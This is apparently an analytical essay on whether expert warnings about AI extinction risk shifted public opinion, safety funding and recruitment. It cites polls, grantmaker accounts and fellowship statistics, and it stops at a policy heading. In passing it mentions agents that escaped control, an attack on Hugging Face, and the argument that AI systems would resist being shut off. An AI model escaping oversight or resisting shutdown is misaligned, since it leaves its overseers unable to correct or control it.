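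Online searches also suggest that the statement had a brief effect. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked when it came out, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero even after hundreds of people had signed the statement, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Search data is a crude measure of concern, since people can worry about something without looking it up.

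To find out why some people rejected the statement, the pollsters asked a new sample to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) sorts the replies of those who disagreed:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
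| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

The most common complaint was about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people said climate change was more urgent. The Center for AI Safety had included the comparison to show how serious the risk was. Some of the people who objected might have agreed with a sentence that said only that the risk deserved attention.

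People mostly argued about AI itself, and distrust of the signatories was not a recurring reason for disagreeing. Some of the arguments depended on the technology of 2023. One respondent, for example, pointed out that Siri could not reliably take down a text message. Someone who disagreed because AI was "not yet" a threat had no reason to change her mind when more experts signed, but might change it after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face.

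### After the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than earlier ones had, but there is little sign that it changed what Americans believed. The three-point rise in negative views of AI in the Reuters/Ipsos polls could be sampling error.

David Shor, a pollster who works for Democrats, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as it had in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. An issue can quickly become more important to voters and still have little influence on how they vote, because people who care more about 21 other issues will probably choose a candidate based on one of those.

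AI already ranked low in June 2025, when a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that the public placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. In various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but people can hold that opinion for years and rarely think about it.

Public support for particular policies can be high. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of American voters backed a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause AI development. But saying yes to a pollster takes little effort, and it doesn't show that a voter would punish a politician who opposed the bill. The best evidence of willingness to act would be whether more people joined organisations, donated or contacted their representatives than in the months before September.

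Shor's result cannot show how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from the summer's news about escaped AI agents, or whether the rise will last. One reason for pollsters to ask the same questions again in spring 2027 is that the climate message lost its effect within six months.

### Where the public is gloomier than the experts

The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are, so it does not simply adopt their views. In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared American adults with AI experts it had found through the field's conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 47% of experts said they felt more excited than concerned about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's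 panel were about as optimistic in 2026 as those Pew surveyed.

These results are compatible with ESPAI's, because a researcher can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still see a 10% chance that it ends in disaster. But they show that Americans' pessimism about AI does not come mainly from adopting the typical expert's outlook. Many people have more personal reasons for concern. In the survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

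The gap also lets people cite expert opinion either to raise concern about AI or to ease it. A campaigner can tell voters that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a company can tell them that most experts expect AI to be good for the country. Voters who heard both might become more worried about extinction and more hopeful about AI's other effects.

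## Effects on research funding

Most AI researchers want society to give safety research a higher priority. The share of ESPAI respondents who want this rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and has stayed around 70% since.

Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, as AI research that aims mainly to reduce risks rather than to make systems more capable. Their examples included work on existential risk, making AI systems easier for humans to interpret, and finding policies that spread the benefits of AI. A respondent who dismissed the risk of extinction could therefore still favor more safety research. In 2023 they gave some respondents a version of the question that added research on biased algorithms, and the answers were about the same.

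The rise came before ChatGPT and both of the 2023 letters. The share rose by one point between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when both letters made headlines. The letters may have brought in money, but they did not change many researchers' minds about what should be funded.

Respondents could also call for more without considering who would pay, because the question included no figure for current spending and no mention of what society should give up. Another 2023 question described the problem of machines that do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

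Nobody has a full count of what the world spends on AI safety research. The main philanthropic funders gave more than half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025, including some money that one fund passed to another. The largest of these donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna says "hundreds of billions of dollars" are going into making AI more capable. Even if that means only $200 billion, the philanthropists' giving equals about 0.3% of it. Total safety spending is higher, because governments pay for some safety research and AI companies employ safety teams whose costs they do not publish. But companies and governments would have to spend about six times as much as the philanthropists for the total to reach 2%.

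Researchers want more safety research than they are getting, but that doesn't show whether saying so has increased funding. Individual funding decisions are a better test because so few people make them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Several of the most important donors have publicly explained their reasons.

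### The 2015 letter and Elon Musk's $10 million

The first grants programme for mainstream academic research on AI safety is the clearest candidate for an effect of these warnings on funding. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. An open letter from the institute and a promise of $10 million from Elon Musk followed. Soon afterwards, the institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of that money. Nearly 300 applied, and 37 projects received grants. Their topics included how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, how such systems could explain their decisions, and how to keep weapons under human control.

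The order of events fits the legitimacy view, but Musk signed the letter himself, so it is very unlikely to have been what convinced him. In August 2014 he had already recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Fortune (2015) attributed the grants to fears about AI that Musk shared with Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates.

The conference and the letter probably had more influence on what Musk could do about his fears. A donor can't achieve much with $10 million unless good researchers are willing to take it. The conference brought together people who might apply, and the letter showed their colleagues that respected people supported such work. The institute also published a longer version of the letter's research priorities with its call for proposals. Without these efforts, Musk might have had to give most of the money to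 the few organisations already working on the problem.

Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined total, because the institute had received more good proposals than it could afford. GiveWell thought it very unlikely that the institute would have funded the extra projects without this grant, but fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere. This is an unusually direct statement about what would have happened without the grant, but it doesn't address the effect of the letter that came before it.

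### What changed Open Philanthropy's mind

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the largest funder of AI safety research, so its reasons for entering the field matter more than any other donor's. Holden Karnofsky, who led its work on AI, explained those reasons at length in 2016.

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy recalls that he first heard the arguments for worrying about AI in 2007, from supporters of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He found the arguments interesting and could not refute them, but he thought the strongest point against them was that nobody with relevant expertise seemed to endorse them. He assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. In 2012 he published a long critique of the institute that listed the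 lack of impressive endorsements among his reasons for doubt.

This is the mechanism the legitimacy view describes. A donor took the experts' silence as evidence that there was no problem, and for years he did not fund work on it.

Karnofsky began to change his mind about AI risk in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the risk, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, but they did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. *Superintelligence* came out the following year. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. He describes the book and the reaction to it as the most dramatic influence on his view of what experts thought.

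Open Philanthropy then paused its investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference, which Karnofsky calls "another major update". Reports from the conference helped convince him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. They impressed him more than the open letter, which he thought was worded too broadly to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

There are two reasons to trust Karnofsky's account of why he changed his mind, even though people often misremember this. He published his doubts about endorsements in 2012, before he had any motive to tell a story about overcoming them. He also credits several other influences, including what he had learned about machine learning and his growing respect for the effective altruism community. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an outside account from September 2016,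 also says that the Future of Life Institute helped to win him over, and it attributes a $5.5 million grant for Russell's new research centre at Berkeley to his change of mind.

Surveys played a much smaller part. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered them when estimating how soon AI might transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought the best available was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited authors, who gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean). This supported his view that there was at least a 10% chance of such a transformation within twenty years. However, he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought, and that people who replied to such polls were unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

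He gave much more weight to long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that they were friends, fairly junior, and not representative of the field. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.) The expert opinion that mattered most to the largest donor was therefore unpublished advice from people he already trusted.

Karnofsky also did something like a small private survey. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Open Philanthropy asked 35 researchers outside its circle for a conversation, making a particular effort to include sceptics, and had 25 conversations. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the subject but seemed broadly supportive of the plans. Karnofsky found fewer strong sceptics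 than he had expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. The conversations made him "slightly" more positive about a plan he was already close to adopting.

The first ESPAI results did not appear until 2017, so they cannot have influenced any of this.

Published concern about AI risk could have discouraged Open Philanthropy from funding work on it, because Open Philanthropy prefers problems that other donors neglect. Karnofsky worried that AI risk was no longer neglected after the reception of *Superintelligence*, the open letter and Musk's gift, but he decided after more investigation that it still was. Another donor with the same preference might have seen the publicity and funded something else.

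Once convinced, Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he resolved to give less weight to missing endorsements in future. This limits how far his case generalises. Expert support removed an obstacle for a donor who then cared more about endorsements, but a later survey would have influenced him less.

### The programmes of 2023

In 2023, governments and companies announced much larger sums. The pause letter came out on 22 March and the extinction statement on 30 May, so neither could have caused a commitment announced before it.

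| Commitment | Announced | Compared with the pause letter | Compared with the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation: $20 million for research on safe learning systems | February 2023 | Before | Before |
| UK government: £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models | 24 April 2023 | After | Before |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for "superalignment" | 5 July 2023 | After | After |
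| OpenAI: $10 million in grants for outside researchers | December 2023 | After | After |

The American programme is not evidence that either letter affected research funding. Open Philanthropy helped pay for it, which suggests that it was prompted by a donor already convinced of the risk rather than by a government responding to headlines.

The British case is less simple, because ministers had announced the taskforce in mid-March, before the pause letter. The £100 million came a month after the letter, which might have affected the amount but not the original plan. The plan was also partly meant to give Britain its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. In June, after the extinction statement, the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth is an investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slower race towards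 what he called God-like AI. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. The extinction statement came too late to explain the funding, but it may have influenced how the government used the money.

OpenAI's commitment to safety research is not enough to show that public warnings increase funding. The company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Sutskever and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had both signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, but they were probably worried enough to start the project without it. Signing in public may have made it harder for them to do nothing afterwards, but no evidence from inside the company shows this. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a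 year after announcing it.

### Who pays for safety research now

By 2026 the sums were far larger. The table gives rough figures for four of the main philanthropic funders. The 2026 column contains projections, and Longview's assumes that the second half of the year will match the first.

| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400 million | $1 billion |
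| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

If these projections are right, the four will give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Most of this growth was expected before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September. Hazell had written in March 2026 that grantmakers would soon be directing more than $1 billion a year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff say they expect their own organisation to move about $1 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation in 2026. They think the field is short of people to find and judge projects, rather than money. If so, a new warning that convinced another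 billionaire to donate might not produce much more research for some time.

Coefficient made its biggest grant for technical safety research so far in July 2026. According to Observer, it committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. Tuna explained her giving earlier in the year by saying that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to make sure that people use it safely. She did not appeal to what most experts believe, and her economic argument does not depend on surveys of AI researchers.

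The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment, with no fixed timetable, to health research and what it calls AI resilience. It planned to give about $1 billion to all its causes in 2026. The $250 million in the table is an estimate of the part for AI resilience. Only some of that is for safety research, because AI resilience includes cybersecurity, protection against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models.

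Governments have also continued to provide funding. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million, some of it from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time of the launch, later told Palisade that the chance of human extinction was about half. His views may well have influenced the project, but through his job rather than through an open letter.

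In September 2026, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Canada and Germany gave C$300 million to LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI systems that can monitor other AI systems. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* suggests that the researchers' warnings had made LawZero's mission more pressing. But two governments are unlikely to have negotiated such a sum in a few weeks, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, explained the investment in terms of national interests, saying it would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that AI was built on Canadian terms. The warnings may have made the announcement easier to defend, and Bengio's years of speaking out may have helped him get meetings with the governments. His Turing Award and his standing in Canadian research would also have helped.

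### What Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map counts

Fortune (2025) reported that one critic, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, had linked more than $1 billion of this money to a small circle of donors in or near the effective altruism movement, whose influence on the agenda she objects to. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A later version of her funding map puts the total at about $2.9 billion.

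Neither figure is an estimate of spending on safety research. Weiss-Blatt documents hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and many of them campaign or write about policy and do no technical research. A map of who funds whom can also include money that donors have promised but may never pay. A commitment of "up to" $160 million, for example, may end up much smaller. The same dollars can also appear twice if one fund gives to another.

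The map is better evidence of how few people provide the money. The funders' own figures also show this, with Coefficient accounting for most of the philanthropic total in 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used Weiss-Blatt's work to argue that the donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Grant figures cannot show that, because they record what donors paid for, not what the public would have believed without them.

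The concentration of funding also casts doubt on the legitimacy view. If expert surveys had made the subject respectable to donors in general, a wider range of foundations would probably be funding it by now. Some have started to, such as Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. But most of the money in 2025 still came from another couple, who had been giving to the cause for ten years.

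### Conviction, wealth and company interest

Three factors other than published expert concern could explain funding for AI safety research. Donors may already have believed in the danger, they may have become richer, or AI companies may pay for safety research because it helps their business.

Donors give because of convictions they already hold. Forbes India traces Tuna and Moskovitz's early interest in AI to effective altruism, though Tuna prefers to talk about the movement's ideas rather than use its name. Musk had read Bostrom's work. A book or a circle of friends seems to have influenced these donors more than any statistic about the field.

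How much donors give, and when, depends in large part on their wealth. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation was one of the fastest-growing sources of money for AI safety research, but it stopped giving that November because FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed. There is no evidence that AI researchers became less worried about AI risk that month.

New wealth from AI companies could now increase funding for AI safety research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that new AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The money would go to all causes, not only AI safety, and it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic's founders have pledged much of their wealth to charity, but the pledges are not legally binding. Funding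 for safety research could grow several times over if the share sales go well, even if expert opinion doesn't change, and could shrink if they go badly, even if people become more afraid.

Stan also notes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly relies on money that depends on those companies' value. A $36 million grant from Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. He and Tuna have moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit from it personally, but how much they can give away still depends on Anthropic's success.

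The role of company interest is harder to assess. A company that sells AI systems has commercial reasons to stop them misbehaving, and paying for safety research may also help it recruit worried scientists or reassure regulators. These motives could explain some of OpenAI's spending even if letters and surveys had no influence. But they do not explain Open Philanthropy's decision in 2015, when it had no stake in any AI company.

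Funders rarely mention surveys when they explain their decisions. In 2016, Karnofsky cited the Müller and Bostrom poll to support his view of how soon advanced AI might arrive, but he did not rely on its figures for catastrophe. The closest recent example is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited grant applications in 2025. It says that many AI researchers and developers "now expect we'll have human-level AI within a decade", but this claim is also about timing, and it names no survey. In their published reasons, these funders do not cite an extinction estimate from ESPAI as grounds for making a grant.

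Surveys and warnings can influence grants even when no one mentions them. A grantmaker who has seen the 5% figure many times may find it easier to defend a proposal to her board, or may not have to defend it because the board has seen the figure too. Perhaps 60 people make most of these decisions, so a researcher could ask nearly all of them which grants they would have made if there had been no surveys or joint statements.

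## Effects on recruitment into safety research

An expert warning can bring someone into safety research only if that person hears about the problem, takes it seriously, decides that working on it would be a sensible career, and finds a place in the field. A warning that helps with the first three steps might still add nobody, because training programmes already turn most applicants away.

### Hearing about the problem

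Most machine-learning researchers had heard of AI safety before the open letters of 2023. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. AI safety was familiar to 76% of the 97, and AI alignment to 41%. Gates did not mention AI safety in the invitations, so the subject is unlikely to have attracted many of them.

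Researchers can have heard of a problem without knowing the arguments about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those emailed. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS. Among respondents, 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, while 33% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Fewer knew the more specialised ideas, with only 21% knowing "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The claim is central to the usual argument for catastrophe, so many researchers who have an opinion on that argument may not know one of its main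 steps.

### Taking it seriously

In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone who thinks a risk is real but exaggerated might sign a cautious statement but is unlikely to change careers over it.

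In Field's survey, the respondents who knew least about safety research also tended to worry least. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, explaining the ideas to more researchers should recruit some of them into safety research. But the correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people also have more reason to read about safety. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from Field's own fellowship programme, which would produce some correlation even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

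Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of rapid AI progress, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

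Gates's interviews seem to have changed more minds. Gates asked each researcher to respond to the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted five or six months later replied. About half (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

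The interviews had no comparison group, and participants were telling a friendly interviewer whether the interview had been worthwhile. A long private conversation also lets a researcher raise objections and get answers, unlike a one-sentence statement. So the interviews show that some AI researchers are open to persuasion, but are poor evidence that open letters persuade them.

### Making it a career

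Gates recorded answers from 55 interviewees about whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. The share among AI researchers in general is probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or better incentives. Other interviewees said they had different interests and skills, or would want to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

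The legitimacy view predicts that researchers stay away because they fear looking foolish, but Gates's team did not report this among the common reasons. People may be reluctant to admit such a fear. Still, a joint statement cannot remove most of the obstacles they did mention. For example, it does not give a computer vision specialist a research question she can work on.

Many of the interviewees also assumed that governments, AI companies or society in general would deal with the problem. A warning signed by the heads of the leading AI companies could strengthen that assumption, since it suggests that powerful people are already handling the problem. Such a warning could make the field more respectable but also lead some people to feel that it doesn't need them.

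By 2025, safety research seemed respectable enough to attract people who were not especially afraid of AI. The evidence comes from comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. One critic claimed that half of recent MATS fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A participant in both an early and a later cohort thought this was "sadly somewhat true", but said that most fellows were very concerned. These are personal impressions, and the critic was also arguing that the quality of fellows had declined. But a field with paid fellowships and famous employers would probably attract some people for ordinary career reasons. Jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have improved the field's reputation as much as any statement about AI risk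 did.

### What recruits say influenced them

The most detailed survey of recruits is from Open Philanthropy, which in 2020 surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes AI safety. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes how respondents divided the credit for their progress among organisations, people, writing and groups. On average, respondents were 20 when they first came across effective altruism or related ideas.

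Two other surveys cover a wider range of people. *EA Survey 2022* asked members of the effective altruism movement what was important in getting them involved. The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked its users which resource most influenced their career plans.

| Survey | Who answered | What they credited |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Up to 217 people, mostly in or near longtermist work | Organisations about 40%, specific people 30%, books and other writing 15%, groups and discussion platforms 10% |
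| EA Survey, 2022 | Members of the effective altruism movement | 80,000 Hours 58%, personal contact 44%, local and university groups 37% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Its own users | 80,000 Hours most influential for 61%, the Centre for Effective Altruism for 7% |

The first row shows percentages of the total credit, while the second shows percentages of people, who could choose several answers. The 61% in the last row is unsurprising, because people who found 80,000 Hours useless would be unlikely to fill in its survey.

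In the 2020 survey, organisations had more influence than friends and advisers, who had more influence than books. The most influential writers were Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. No expert survey or joint statement was among the leading influences in these surveys.

The three surveys are weaker evidence for the by-product view than they look. Rose thinks that most of the influences in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018, so it can't show the effect of the 2023 letters. Open Philanthropy also invited mainly people it or its advisers already knew. A government scientist who read the extinction statement in a newspaper and transferred to an AI safety institute would probably not appear in any of the surveys. Rose's respondents were mostly success stories, so people put off by the warnings were largely missing.

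Expert opinion could also have reached recruits through the sources they did name. For example, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cited the poll he and Müller had run, and a friend who recommends the field may have found it easier to do so after Hinton spoke out. 80,000 Hours says in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it narrowed its main focus to helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence. Anything that influenced that decision will also influence the careers of the charity's readers, even if they never hear about it.

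### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most famous AI researchers to have become publicly alarmed, and both attribute their alarm mainly to the progress of AI itself, which fits the by-product view. Hinton has said he came to think digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once. Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years without acting on them. He has said that ChatGPT made him expect human-level AI much sooner, and that he then began to worry about the future of his children and grandson.

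Other people do cite them. Field, for instance, begins his paper by naming both men and their prizes to show that serious scientists are worried. But nobody has measured how many people entered safety research because of either man, and the 2020 survey of recruits took place too early to cover this.

Bengio's practical influence is easier to see. His nonprofit, LawZero, had about ten technical researchers in 2025, and MATS lists it among the groups its fellows could work with in summer 2026. A respected researcher who starts a laboratory creates positions for other people, which matters a great deal in a field where many recruits cannot find one. Hinton has mostly used his fame to warn the public.

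### How many people do safety research

By one count, organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of an estimated 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical research grew from about 300 to 600, while policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. The figures are rough, because they rely on public information and guesses about how much of each organisation's work concerned safety. They also leave out many academics. A researcher at one university centre estimated that it had 18 technical staff, compared with ten in the count. Even if the true number of technical researchers were double the 2025 figure, it would be only about 1% of the number of recent AI authors whom O'Donovan and colleagues contacted for the UCL survey.

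Technical research began to grow faster around 2020, before ChatGPT and the open letters, so neither can have started the acceleration. Non-technical work began to grow faster around 2023, which could be explained by either the letters or ChatGPT. Many of the new jobs came from governments, with offices in Britain, the European Union and the United States accounting for 85 of the 489 non-technical staff on the 2025 list. If the warnings helped to persuade governments to open these offices, they contributed to recruitment indirectly.

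A better baseline may appear soon. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt in spring 2026 to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. The author expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. Repeating the count in 2027 would show whether growth changed after the warnings of September 2026, but it would not explain why.

### Why more applicants need not mean more researchers

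Applications to AI safety programs have grown much faster than the field. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, reported that applications to MATS were rising by 70% a year and asked whether AI safety was growing at the same rate. The field almost certainly grew more slowly, since the estimated number of technical researchers only doubled between 2022 and 2025, while growth of 70% a year would have meant a nearly fivefold increase. Applications to BlueDot Impact's introductory AI safety courses were growing even faster than those to MATS, by a factor of 4.7 a year.

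Most of the extra applicants to MATS did not get in. The program accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 but only 4.3% in the summer of 2025. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. MATS made about 120 offers, and 108 people accepted.

If a frightening open letter had doubled the number of applicants to 4,400, MATS would still have made about 120 offers. It might have found better fellows, but it would have trained the same number.

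None of these figures covers only the weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023 or after Jacob Coxon's resignation. MATS had an application deadline on 6 September 2026, two days before Coxon resigned, so his post cannot have influenced anyone who applied in that round. Comparing that round with the next would give a first indication of whether the September warnings led to more applications, provided that MATS advertised both similarly.

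The main bottleneck is a shortage of senior researchers, according to MATS's late-2025 interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. This puts people who become interested through a news story at a disadvantage, because even very able ones may know nobody in the field.

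A shortage of willing mentors cannot be the whole explanation. MATS planned to accept 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, down from 100% in the summer of 2022. It had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in the summer of 2026. Either MATS considers most of these applicants unsuitable, or something else, such as money, staff or office space, also limits its size.

The people who run the field seem to agree that it needs experienced people more than it needs a larger workforce. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers who were about to attend a private summit on existential risk shared their answers to a survey. The organisers reported that attendees broadly agreed in memos that a lack of talent, rather than funding, was holding AI safety back. But when respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety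 research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. One respondent wrote that attracting experienced people who could start and lead organisations was much more important than attracting juniors. The organisers had invited people who largely shared a way of thinking about AI, so the views of this influential network may not represent the whole field.

The field can therefore have a shortage of talent and a surplus of applicants at the same time. An expert warning that convinced ten professors to supervise safety research would relieve the shortage more than one that convinced a thousand students to apply.

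Training programmes are trying to add places. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026 and opened a track for people who want to found organisations or help recruit others. But the people MATS interviewed expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical workers within two to five years, and to increase demand for people with good judgement about what to study. A student who chooses safety research because of a warning in 2026 may finish her training after many entry-level jobs have gone.

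### Joining AI companies and leaving them

Concern about AI can also lead people to build it. Another commenter on Kidd's post had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit through workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect he could remember was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left saying he would work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job unrelated to machine learning and went to OpenAI to make its systems more capable. The commenter still thought that the workshops had probably done more good than harm. This single case is not evidence of how often this happens.

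Career advice can also lead people into work on AI capabilities. A commenter on *EA meta funding landscape report* argued that 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other organisation for the many people with ties to effective altruism who now do such work. MATS has acknowledged that training people who do not particularly care about existential risk might help them advance capabilities sooner, and gave this as a reason to keep selecting for concern about the risk. This makes the dispute over whether its recent fellows have that concern more significant.

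Alumni figures are not enough to determine how much recruitment helps AI companies make their systems more capable. MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 of its alumni work at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the UK AI Security Institute and independent research groups. A safety researcher at an AI company may make its models less dangerous, and may also make them more reliable and therefore easier to sell. Some alumni would have found the same jobs without the fellowship. MATS could learn more by also tracking applicants it narrowly rejected.

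Warnings can also persuade people to leave AI companies. Hinton and Robert O'Callahan both left Google, but their departures may not have slowed the company, because a large company can usually replace one engineer or adviser. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may lose someone who would have noticed a danger or argued for delaying a release, even if the public gains a better-informed critic.

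People who leave one AI company over safety sometimes join another. Jan Leike began leading alignment research at Anthropic soon after resigning from OpenAI. His move transferred an experienced researcher to a competitor but did not change the total number of safety researchers.

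## Effects on policy

Officials have clearly cited expert statements about AI, but it is harder to show that the statements put AI risk on the policy agenda, and harder still to show that they changed what governments enacted.

### How politicians and campaigners quote the experts

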